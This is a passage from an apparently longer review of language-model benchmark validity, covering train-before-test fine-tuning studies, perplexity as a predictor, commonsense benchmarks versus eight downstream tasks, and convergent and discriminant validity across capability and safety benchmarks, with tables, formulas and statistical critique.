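where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computing used in training, $c_e$ is the point at which models start to beat guessing, $r$ is the accuracy of guessing and $\varepsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average gap between newer and older models trained with the same amount of computing. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics problems, and measured the gap again.

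| Benchmark | Gap as released (points) | Gap after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the gaps after fine-tuning was statistically significant. There was also no significant gap on HellaSwag or ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, in their usual format. That format does not show the model a list of options, and counts whichever option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. A significant gap appeared only when the prompt listed the options and asked the model to pick one. On MMLU, removing the list cut the gap to 0.8 points. Newer models therefore seem to have led on MMLU mainly because they were better at multiple-choice questions, not because they had memorised the answers or knew more.

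As a further check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only the older models on the task data and compared them with the original versions. The fine-tuned models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, similar to the gaps between newer and older models. Fine-tuning both groups then removed the gaps.

The effect was large enough to change which model family looked best. As released, Qwen 1.5 beat Llama 2, while Pythia, an older family, did no better than guessing. After fine-tuning, all three had similar accuracy at the same amount of training compute.

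Whether a buyer should care about a lead from this kind of practice depends on the job. Being good at picking lettered options is of little use outside tests, but a model's practice at solving word problems could help a buyer whose work involves calculations. The original ranking might be the better guide for that buyer.

### Sixty-one models, 24 benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether giving every model the same practice would make different benchmarks agree. Their models had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters and came from six families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi. The procedure, which they call train-before-test, had four steps:

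1. Test all 61 models on 24 benchmarks as released, without examples in the prompt. This is direct evaluation.
2. Fine-tune each model separately for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 of the benchmark's own training examples. Try three learning rates, which set how strongly each example changes the model, and keep the version that does best on a separate set of questions. This gives 61 × 24 = 1,464 tuned models.
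3. Test each tuned model on the benchmark that matches its training.
4. Rank the 61 models on every benchmark, and compute Kendall's tau for all 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Mean tau rose from 0.52 under direct evaluation to 0.76 after fine-tuning. On average, two benchmarks therefore put 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Both exceptions involved Social-IQA, a test of reasoning about social situations. Its tau with another commonsense benchmark, CommonsenseQA, fell from 0.72 to 0.59.

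The biggest change was on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions from search logs that models answer in free text. Its mean tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. As released, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 ranked around 50th of 61, below a GPT-2 model about a tenth of its size. After fine-tuning, it ranked 14th. The released model probably already contained many of the answers but didn't output them in the expected form.

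Direct evaluation gave inconsistent rankings even among benchmarks of the same kind.

| Category | Benchmarks | Mean tau, direct | Mean tau, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 9 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 4 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Question answering | 5 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Physics, biology and chemistry | 2 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 2 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

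The last three rows are each based on a single pair of benchmarks. After fine-tuning, agreement across categories was almost as high as agreement within them, with means from 0.66 to 0.81. If this extends to other tasks, someone who plans to fine-tune a model has less need for a benchmark that closely resembles their task.

Noise in the scores doesn't explain the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues counted two models as tied unless their scores differed significantly, mean tau still rose from 0.58 to 0.77. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) found a similar rise, from 0.51 to 0.74, in an earlier version of the paper that used one learning rate throughout.

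Putting five worked examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, raised mean tau from 0.52 to 0.61. This gain is more than a third of the gain from fine-tuning, at a small fraction of the cost. Adding examples is also possible with commercial models that customers can't fine-tune.

### Perplexity as a predictor

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well they do this on a given text:

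$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave each token $w_i$, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Because models divide text into tokens differently, Zhang and colleagues used a related measure, bits per byte, which adds up $-\log_2 p$ over the text and divides by its length in bytes.

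The researchers measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, questions from the StackExchange forums and abstracts of scientific papers. All the text dated from 2025, after the models' release, so no model could have memorised it. They left out the Gemma models, for which their software measured perplexity unreliably.

Under direct evaluation, the mean tau between perplexity rankings and benchmark rankings was only 0.48, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.74. For base models, perplexity rankings from before fine-tuning had a mean tau of 0.78 with benchmark rankings from after it. Someone choosing a base model to fine-tune could therefore have learned about as much from its perplexity as from fine-tuning it on a different benchmark. For instruction-tuned models, the mean tau was only 0.51, because instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores while making models worse at predicting ordinary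 text.

Larger models tend to have lower perplexity and to do better after fine-tuning, so size alone could produce much of this correlation. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) removed differences in size by making 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model. The versions differed in training objective and in how the training text was selected and labelled. The researchers fine-tuned every version on three kinds of task and checked how often each measure had correctly predicted the better version across all 1,225 pairs.

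| Measure before fine-tuning | Commonsense | Answering from retrieved documents | Answering from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing stretches of text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on the retrieval task, with five examples | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Score on the memory task, with five examples | 44% | 45% | 47% |

Ordinary perplexity did worse here than guessing, which would be right half the time. This is likely because some versions had learned to fill in missing stretches of text. That seems to prepare a model well for fine-tuning, but ordinary perplexity doesn't measure it. Few released models differ in this way, so the negative relationship may not apply to them. Still, the result means we can't assume that the strong link Zhang and colleagues found holds among models of the same size.

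The last row supports Zhang and colleagues' criticism of direct evaluation. Zeng and colleagues tested each version on the memory task before and after fine-tuning it for that task, and the version that scored higher before fine-tuning also scored higher afterward in only 47% of pairs.

### One factor behind the scores

Zhang and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. Under direct evaluation, one combination explained 70% of the variation. After fine-tuning, it explained 86%, or 93% among the Qwen models alone.

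They describe the fine-tuned scores as "essentially rank one", meaning that a single number for each model, the main factor, would reproduce nearly all of its scores. They suggest that the other factors under direct evaluation may reflect how much each model had trained for particular tasks. But the remaining 14% is enough to reorder models that are close together on the main factor. That factor also rises with training compute, so it may mostly measure scale in a set where the largest model is 200 times the size of the smallest.

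### How much of the agreement comes from size

Grouping the 61 models by size, in whole billions of parameters, leaves only 198 of the 1,830 possible pairs within a group. The overall tau of 0.76 therefore mostly reflects comparisons between models of different sizes. Zhang and colleagues also calculated agreement within the groups that had at least five models.

| Parameters | Models | Mean tau, direct | Mean tau, fine-tuned |
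|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 12 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 11 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 5 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 5 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 5 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All sizes | 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

After fine-tuning, agreement between benchmarks is lower within every size group than over all sizes, as expected from restriction of range. For a company whose hardware limits it to models of about 7 billion parameters, the relevant tau is 0.28, which means that two benchmarks rank 64% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 88% over all sizes. The individual figures are imprecise because each group contains so few models, but agreement in all three groups above 6 billion parameters is well below the overall average.

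Size doesn't explain all of the improvement, because both columns describe the same models and fine-tuning raised agreement in every group. Low agreement may also matter less than it seems. Six of the eight models in the 7-billion group are base and instruction-tuned versions of three Qwen models. If the two versions of a model are almost equally good after the same fine-tuning, their order is mostly noise, and picking the wrong one makes little difference.

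The results within families also depend on the range of sizes.

| Family | Smallest to largest model | Mean tau, direct | Mean tau, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Qwen | 0.5 to 14 billion | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Gemma | 2 to 9 billion | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Llama | 1 to 8 billion | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Yi | 6 to 9 billion | 0.25 | 0.30 |

After fine-tuning, only the Pythia family comes close to the "near-perfect" within-family agreement that the abstract of the 2025 version described. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agreement stayed low for Yi because its models were all trained with similar amounts of compute.

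Pythia's improvement probably came about because many of its models were guessing before fine-tuning, which left their order largely random, and fine-tuning taught them enough about the task for the larger models to pull ahead. The models all learned from the same collection of text, so evening out differences in practice can't explain the improvement. Train-before-test thus seems to help in two ways, by giving models equal practice and by lifting weak models above chance. Leading models seldom score at chance on benchmarks like these, so only equal practice would help much in comparing them.

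### The benchmarks left out

Zhang and colleagues started with 37 benchmarks that had at least 1,000 training examples, and excluded 13. Seven required models to write out their answers, which made the benchmarks slow to run and too hard for the smallest models. On another five, more than a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, didn't improve with fine-tuning. They excluded the last, Paws-EN, because its direct-evaluation ranking correlated negatively with nearly all the others, which they attributed to an unusual prompt.

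Excluding benchmarks because fine-tuning failed on them probably made the method look better. Zhang and colleagues don't report averages with these benchmarks included, but the possible effect can be estimated. Restoring the last six would add 159 benchmark pairs to the original 276. If those pairs had a mean tau of 0.52 after fine-tuning, the same as the original direct-evaluation average, the overall figure would fall from 0.76 to 0.67. For the overall figure to fall to 0.52, the added pairs would have to average about 0.10. The exclusions may therefore have exaggerated the improvement, but they probably don't account for all of it. Leaving out Paws-EN also raised the direct-evaluation average, which makes the improvement from fine-tuning look smaller.

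The missing written-answer benchmarks are a bigger gap, because people mostly use language models to write. Only two, NQ-Open and GSM8K, remained. Their rankings were almost unrelated under direct evaluation, with a tau of 0.06. Fine-tuning raised tau to 0.62, which is still below the average for all benchmarks. Most of the 24 benchmarks also date from before 2022, because newer ones seldom come with training data.

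### The choice of training data

Even when training data exists, the choice of data can affect the results. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on four different sets of 1,000 examples. Its accuracy on the competition problems of MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points across the four sets. Giving every model the same data may therefore still favor some models over others.

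Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs no separate training set. It first trains the model on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. The model then answers each benchmark question many times and is rewarded for giving its most common answer. This second stage does not use the correct answers. In their tests, the method made the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks much more consistent, and accuracy on MATH-500 varied by less than one point when they changed the initial question.

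Wang and Heckel also compared a base model with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In the reported results, the tuned versions led by an average of 27 points. After Wang and Heckel applied their method to all the models, the gap almost vanished, although a version trained on the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead.

### Who should use the fine-tuned ranking

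That 27-point gap matters little to someone who plans to train the model further, because the base model can catch up, but someone who wants to use the model without training it needs the version that already works. Zhang and colleagues likewise distinguish a model's potential from its performance as released, and they don't intend train-before-test to replace direct evaluation.

For people who use models as released, the relevant result is still the mean tau of 0.52 from direct evaluation. Part of the disagreement between benchmarks is real information for them, because a model that has had more training on a task may do it better. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well a fine-tuned ranking on one benchmark predicts direct-evaluation results on another, so they provide no evidence that these users should prefer the fine-tuned ranking.

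People who fine-tune have better evidence, but all of it comes from other test sets. Zhang and colleagues expect the rankings to carry over to practitioners' own tasks, but did not test this in an application. Anyone with enough data to fine-tune one model can also fine-tune several and compare them on their own task. A published ranking of fine-tuned models would be most useful for deciding which few to try, especially when the candidates differ a lot in size.

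## Commonsense benchmarks and eight tasks that need common sense

People who use a language model without training it further need to know whether its benchmark scores predict its results on other tasks. Gevers and Daelemans tested this for common sense, the everyday knowledge that readers use to fill in what a text leaves unsaid. They ran 23 models on four popular commonsense benchmarks and on eight downstream tasks that also seem to need common sense. The models' benchmark rankings clearly predicted their rankings on only two of the eight tasks. Removing or rewording flawed benchmark questions did not improve the predictions.

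### The benchmarks and their repairs

The 23 models are free to download, have between 1 and 72 billion parameters and date from 2022 to 2024. Nine are older base models from the Pythia and OPT families. The other 14 are instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral families.

| Benchmark | What the model has to choose | Repaired version | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Which of two people or things fills a blank | WinoWhat | Reworded so that the blank comes last |
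| HellaSwag | The plausible continuation of an everyday scene | GoldenSwag | Cut from about 10,000 questions to 1,500 |
| Social IQA | A likely motive, reaction or consequence | Filtered Social IQA | Cut from about 2,000 questions to 1,300 |
| Physical IQA | A sensible way to use everyday objects | Physical IQA-RUP | Reworded |

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, and a blank stands for the one who "had less time to get ready for school". The answer is Robert, but changing "less" to "more" makes it Samuel. People get 94% of such questions right. A WinoWhat-style version might end "so the one with less time to get ready was", followed by the blank.

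The repairs respond to real faults. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had a language model check all 10,042 public HellaSwag questions, and it marked 85% of them as having implausible wrong answers. One wrong answer recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. The researchers also tested ten models with the question deleted and only the possible endings shown. About 68% of the models' choices stayed the same, and for 18% of the questions, all ten models still chose the right ending.

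A different problem with Social IQA is that a question can have more than one reasonable answer. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) had people rate the plausibility of every answer to 125 Social IQA questions. The official answers averaged 3.86 and the highest-rated answers averaged 3.98, so the official answer was not always the one people found most plausible.

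Gevers and Daelemans also ran three control benchmarks that don't target common sense: parts of the grammar test BLiMP, three mathematics and logic subjects from a corrected version of MMLU, and the hardest part of GPQA. If these predict the downstream tasks just as well, the commonsense benchmarks probably only measure how capable a model is in general.

### The eight tasks

| Downstream task | Items | What the model has to work out |
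|---|---|---|
| CEI | 31 | What a speaker feels |
| SARC7 | about 100 | Which of seven kinds of sarcasm a remark shows |
| False Beliefs | 192 | Where a character thinks an object is |
| Indirect Requests | 64 | Whether a speaker is hinting at a request |
| Presupposition | 201 | What a sentence takes for granted |
| Implicature | 121 | What a sentence suggests without stating it |
| TimeDial | 60 | Which time or duration fits a dialogue |
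| TRIP | about 100 | Which of two stories is physically possible |

The False Beliefs passages follow a well-known test from child psychology. In an example from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Sean puts a book in a box and leaves the room, and Anna moves it to a basket. The passage ends "Sean thinks the book is in the", and the right answer is the box. In other versions, Sean watches Anna move the book, so the right answer is the basket. The 192 passages are variations on only 12 stories, so they provide less independent information than 192 unrelated passages would.

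*Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics* (Storks, Gao and colleagues, 2021) introduces TRIP. Each item has two stories of about five sentences that differ in only one sentence. In one pair, Ann unplugs the telephone in both stories. She later writes in a book in one story, while in the other she hears the telephone ring, which is impossible.

*CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) contains remarks whose literal meaning is misleading. In one example, a programmer accidentally wipes out most of the day's work, and a teammate sighs, "Well, that went... great." The model has to choose among eight emotions, and the correct answer is sadness.

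### Scoring by log-likelihood

No model wrote an answer in this study. Gevers and Daelemans instead calculated how probable each model found each possible answer, and counted the most probable one as its choice. If $x$ is the question and an answer $y$ has $m$ tokens, the score is the average log-probability of those tokens:

$$\text{Score}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ln p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

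Averaging keeps long answers from ranking lower just because they contain more tokens, but it can favor them instead. The first few words of a text are the hardest to predict, so longer answers tend to have higher averages. On HellaSwag, Chizhov and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the correct answer was the longest and 59% when it wasn't.

Four of the downstream tasks use the same few labels in every item, and a model may give a label a higher probability simply because the word is common. For these tasks, Gevers and Daelemans took each label's log-probability after the question and subtracted its log-probability when "N/A" replaced the question. Suppose a model gives "joy" a probability of 0.10 and "sadness" 0.08 after a scenario, but 0.12 and 0.04 after "N/A". The scenario makes joy slightly less likely and sadness twice as likely, so the adjusted choice is sadness.

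This method gives the same result every time and works the same way for every task. It also lets researchers test base models, which often don't follow instructions.

### Whether repair improves prediction

Most repairs hardly changed the ranking of the models. The four original benchmarks had an average rank correlation of about 0.92 with each other, compared with about 0.75 for the four repaired ones. Nearly all of that difference came from WinoWhat. No repaired version was reliably better than its original at predicting performance on the downstream tasks.

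The clearest difference favoured an original benchmark. WinoGrande correlated with False Beliefs at a rho of 0.883, compared with 0.351 for WinoWhat. With 23 models, the 95% intervals are about 0.73 to 0.95 and −0.08 to 0.67, respectively, and they would be wider if they accounted for similarities between models from the same family.

It is not obvious why rewording WinoGrande had such a large effect. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) first tested the reworded sentences on ten models. Accuracy fell from 60–78% to 53–70%, but the order of the models barely changed, and the scores give a rho of 0.94 between the two versions. Seven of the ten models scored between 53% and 59% on WinoWhat, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so their order is uncertain. But the standard error of each score is only about 1.5 points and the scores span 17 points, so noise alone is unlikely to explain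 a fall from 0.883 to 0.351.

The two studies used different models and different scoring. The earlier one summed log-probabilities, and for the original WinoGrande it scored the words after the blank rather than the answer. Either difference might have affected the results. The WinoWhat result therefore shows only that one reworded benchmark, scored in one way, predicted worse, which isn't enough to conclude that rewording generally makes benchmarks less predictive.

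Filtering out questions with absurd wrong answers leaves the ranking of models much the same, because those answers make a question easier for nearly every model, and removing the question lowers nearly all the scores. Filtering is still useful to someone who wants to know what a score means, but it gives a buyer no new information about which model to choose.

### Which tasks the benchmarks predicted

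After correction for multiple testing, the commonsense benchmarks had significant positive correlations mainly with False Beliefs and TRIP. They also correlated with SARC7 on accuracy, but less consistently on macro-F1, which averages the F-scores of the labels, giving rare and common labels equal weight. None had a significant positive correlation with CEI, Presupposition, TimeDial or Indirect Requests. Several had significant negative correlations with Implicature on macro-F1, meaning that models with better commonsense scores tended to do worse on that task.

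Gevers and Daelemans also measured how far models' positions differed between the benchmark and downstream rankings. The table gives averages over all eight tasks, with accuracy as the metric. The last row, calculated for comparison, shows the values expected for 23 models if the two rankings were unrelated.

| Benchmark | Mean rho | Mean places moved | Mean top-three overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical IQA | 0.38 | 5.65 | 0.21 |
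| WinoGrande | 0.34 | 5.73 | 0.25 |
| HellaSwag | 0.34 | 5.90 | 0.10 |
| Social IQA | 0.28 | 6.28 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated rankings | 0 | 7.65 | 0.08 |

A model moved about six places on average, less than two places better than chance. On macro-F1, the average was between six and seven places. Average top-three overlap was at most 0.25 for every benchmark, original or repaired, so someone who shortlisted a benchmark's top three models would typically have found about one of the task's top three.

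These averages combine two tasks that the benchmarks predicted fairly well with six that they mostly didn't, so they understate how useful WinoGrande was for False Beliefs. But the strong correlations may overstate how well the benchmarks predict performance, because the set includes both old and new models. If two tests both ranked the 14 newer models above the nine Pythia and OPT models but ordered the models within each group at random, their rho would still average 0.72. In reality the two groups probably overlap, with some large OPT models beating the smallest new ones. Even so, a rho of 0.883 over this set is weak evidence of how well WinoGrande would rank, say, five recent models of similar size.

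### Partial correlation

A buyer who knows a model's size and its score on a general test learns nothing more from a commonsense benchmark whose results can be predicted from those two figures. Such a benchmark would have no incremental validity, like SimLex-999 in the comparison of window sizes.

Some of the controls predicted downstream results. The mathematics and logic questions predicted performance on False Beliefs, which has no mathematics, and the grammar questions predicted accuracy on TimeDial. General capability could therefore explain some of the commonsense correlations too.

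Partial correlation is a way to check. One uses the control variables to predict the benchmark ranks and the downstream ranks, subtracts the predictions, and correlates what is left. With a single control $z$, the result is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If scores on a benchmark and a task have a correlation of 0.70, and each has a correlation of 0.80 with model size, their partial correlation controlling for model size is (0.70 − 0.64)/0.36, or 0.17, so most of the original correlation came from size.

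When Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and the control benchmarks, no correlation remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Some correlations were still large, especially the one between HellaSwag and TRIP.

With only 23 models, this test could hardly have come out otherwise. A correlation over 23 models has 21 degrees of freedom, and each control variable uses one. Controlling for size uses one, distinguishing six families uses five, and the three control benchmarks use three if each is entered separately, which leaves 12. A partial correlation then has to exceed 0.53 to be significant in a single test, compared with 0.41 without controls. If all 64 pairs of benchmarks and tasks count as one set of tests, a single strong result would have to reach about 0.79.

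Even without the correction, a true partial correlation of 0.5 would reach significance less than half the time. The controls also remove real differences between models but leave the noise. Suppose 80% of the variance in a task's scores is real and 20% is noise. If the controls account for three quarters of the real part, half of what remains is noise. The lack of significant results is therefore weak evidence against the benchmarks, and 23 models are too few to settle the question.

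### Predicting a family that the regression has not seen

Gevers and Daelemans also ran a more practical test, leave-one-family-out prediction. They set aside one of the six model families, fitted a regression to the other five, and used it to predict the downstream scores of the models in the sixth. They repeated this for each family, which gave 23 predictions per task. Setting aside whole families matters because a regression can easily predict a model's scores if it was fitted to other models from the same family, as may have happened with Llama 2 in Schaeffer and colleagues' regressions.

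The method was ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights that makes it steadier when there is little data. One version used only model size and the average control score. Three others added the average score on the original commonsense benchmarks, the repaired ones, or both.

They measured success with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

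where $y_i$ is a model's actual score, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted score and $\bar{y}$ is the average of the actual scores. A perfect prediction gives 1. Guessing the average for every model gives 0, and predictions worse than that give a negative value, which is possible here because the regression never saw the models it was predicting.

For the two tasks that improved most, the table shows the best result with commonsense scores. The controls-only column is the best result minus the reported gain.

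| Task and measure | Controls only | Best with commonsense scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs, accuracy | −0.283 | 0.483 | 0.766 |
| False Beliefs, macro-F1 | −0.424 | 0.271 | 0.695 |
| TRIP, accuracy | 0.040 | 0.451 | 0.411 |
| TRIP, macro-F1 | 0.007 | 0.397 | 0.390 |

More than a third of the 0.766 gain for False Beliefs comes from the controls-only regression being worse than guessing the average, so the figure of 0.483 is more informative. It means the typical error was about 28% smaller than the error from always guessing the average. For TRIP it was about 26% smaller. Reductions of this size are useful, but they don't allow precise predictions of a model's score.

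The controls-only regression probably made poor predictions because it relied on model size. On WinoGrande, Gevers and colleagues found that the 66-billion-parameter OPT model scored 69%, the same as a Llama 2 model about a tenth of its size. A regression fitted to newer families, in which large models do well, will predict far too high a score for OPT. The control benchmarks could have corrected this, but many of these models are small and probably score close to chance on GPQA.

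So the commonsense scores may have helped prediction mainly by measuring how good a model was for its size. A better general measure, such as an average over many benchmarks, might have done the same. Gevers and Daelemans have shown incremental validity over weak controls, but nobody knows how much would remain with stronger controls.

Results for the other tasks were modest or mixed. Presupposition had an $R^2$ of 0.242 on accuracy and 0.077 on macro-F1. Implicature and Indirect Requests had an $R^2$ above zero only on macro-F1, and TimeDial only on accuracy. For CEI and SARC7, every regression was worse than guessing the average. Gevers and Daelemans treat all of these figures as descriptive because they are based on only six families and because choosing the best of three regressions slightly inflates the results.

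### How noise weakens a correlation

Noisy downstream scores can make a benchmark look like a poor predictor, just as noise limits how well two benchmarks can agree. The general formula for this effect, known as attenuation, is

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_x \, \text{rel}_y}$$

where $\text{rel}_x$ and $\text{rel}_y$ are the reliabilities of the two tests.

CEI, with 31 items, is the extreme case. Chun and colleagues found that language models chose the right emotion about 25% of the time. At that accuracy, a score on 31 items has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/31), or 7.8 points. If the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, the reliability is 25/(25 + 60.5), or 0.29.

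HellaSwag has so many questions that noise in its scores hardly matters. If its true correlation with CEI were 0.8, the observed correlation would average about 0.8 × √0.29, or 0.43. Significance over 23 models requires 0.41, so even an excellent predictor would reach it in a single test only about half the time. With 310 CEI items, the expected correlation would be 0.72.

The real reliability could be somewhat higher, because all the models answer the same items, so an unusually hard set lowers every score without affecting the ranking. But the calculation assumes that every answer in the key is right, which is doubtful for CEI. Three trained annotators labelled each of the original 300 scenarios, and all three agreed on only 14% of them. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.06 and 0.25 for the different kinds of remark. In one scenario,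 someone tells a sibling who is skipping their turn to cook, "don't worry about me", and the three annotators chose sadness, surprise and joy.

Gevers and Daelemans removed the CEI scenarios with ambiguous labels, which is why so few were left. This made the answers less ambiguous but increased the sampling error, so a weak correlation with CEI is almost no evidence for or against the benchmarks.

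### Why most of the correlations were weak

Noise can't explain all of these results. Presupposition has 201 items, slightly more than False Beliefs, and still had no significant positive correlation with any benchmark. Implicature had a reliably negative relationship, which noise would not produce from a positive one. That task may reward something other than capability. "Some of the guests left" normally suggests that not all of them did, but it is logically consistent with all of them having left, and stronger models might lean towards the logical reading.

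Flaws in the benchmarks are another possible cause. If a model can answer most HellaSwag questions without reading them, its score may have little to do with understanding everyday events. But if flaws were the cause, the repaired versions should have predicted better, and they didn't. The flawed originals also predicted performance well on False Beliefs and TRIP. The repairs may have left the worst problems in place, since removing bad questions doesn't change the kind of question that remains. Chizhov and colleagues consider HellaSwag a weak measure of common sense, but allow that it may still be a useful signal when combined with other benchmarks.

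The results best fit the idea that these tasks don't share a single skill. Working out where Sean will look for a book and recognising what a sentence takes for granted both need unstated knowledge, but a model could easily be good at one and bad at the other. Gevers and Daelemans tested whether narrower skills fit the results better by sorting the tasks into three groups: social and emotional reasoning, implied meaning, and physical or everyday events. Benchmarks should have predicted tasks in their own group best. Overall, they correlated less with those tasks than with tasks in other groups, though tasks about physical events came closest to the expected pattern.

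A more direct test would be to correlate scores on the eight downstream tasks with one another. If the tasks are reliable but their scores hardly correlate, no single commonsense benchmark could predict them all, however well designed.

### Multiple-choice tests on both sides

Gevers and Daelemans tentatively suggest that the benchmarks predicted two of the tasks best because those two are the most like the benchmarks. Choosing between two TRIP stories is much like choosing a HellaSwag ending, and in both cases the scoring rewards a model for finding the sensible text more probable. A model can do this without understanding why the other text is wrong. The models that Storks and colleagues trained in 2021 picked the possible story up to 78% of the time, but they also identified the conflicting sentences and the physical facts behind the conflict for at most 11% of the items.

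All eight downstream tasks are multiple-choice, so they don't test whether a model can write a suitable reply, as a company's chatbot must do when customers are annoyed.

Likelihood scoring and written answers can rank models differently on the same questions. Chizhov and colleagues tested two 32-billion-parameter models on HellaSwag both ways. Scored by likelihood, OLMo 2 beat Qwen 2.5 by 87% to 84%. When the models were given all the options and wrote the letter or number of their choice, Qwen 2.5 won by 92% to 86%.

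## Whether benchmarks measure what their names say

People often pick a benchmark by its name, such as a "refusal" benchmark for a chatbot that must turn down dangerous requests or a "reasoning" benchmark for work that needs careful analysis. The name is a useful guide only if benchmarks that share it rank models alike and benchmarks with other names rank them somewhat differently. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this for 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Capability benchmarks mostly ranked models alike whatever their label, while safety benchmarks often ranked them differently from others of their own kind.

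### Convergent and discriminant validity

Tests have convergent validity when they are meant to measure the same thing and their scores agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of MATH and FrontierMath, two sets of mathematics problems. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that scores above average on one should also do so on the other. Discriminant validity requires that scores on tests of different things agree less. If a mathematics benchmark correlates as highly with a reading benchmark as with other mathematics benchmarks, its ranking may reflect general ability and nothing specific to mathematics.

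The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined the two ideas in 1959 and added a check on the method of measurement. Suppose researchers measure both shyness and anxiety in two ways, with a questionnaire and by asking friends. The two shyness scores should correlate more strongly than the shyness and anxiety questionnaires do. If the questionnaires correlate more strongly, their scores partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

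These checks help a buyer who has no results from the job yet, though they don't establish criterion validity. If benchmarks of one concept agree, it hardly matters which one the buyer uses, but if they disagree, the buyer has to look at their questions. If a label makes no difference to the ranking, an average over many benchmarks would work as well as the benchmarks with that label.

### Sorting 56 benchmarks by concept

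Desai and colleagues tested 53 instruction-tuned models from 31 families on 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks. Benchmark papers describe what they measure in many different ways, so the researchers grouped similar descriptions under four capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven safety labels (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias).

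They then dropped eight benchmarks, four because the best model barely beat the median model, and four because their ranking of three models differed from the one in HELM, an older public collection of results. Three models are very few to judge a ranking by, but the answers did reveal faults in the benchmarks. For instance, the instructions for bAbI, a set of puzzles, limited answers to a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two, such as "west north", and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

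For the remaining 48 benchmarks, the researchers computed Spearman's rho between every pair of rankings. They bootstrapped by resampling whole model families instead of single models.

They also checked the pattern question by question, using 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. One version of the prediction gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. In both versions, the probability of a correct answer was

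$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the ability of model $m$ and $b_i$ is the difficulty of question $i$. If separate abilities predict the hidden answers no better than a single one, the two benchmarks probably measure much the same thing.

The researchers scored the predictions by AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table shows how much AUC rose with separate abilities.

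| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

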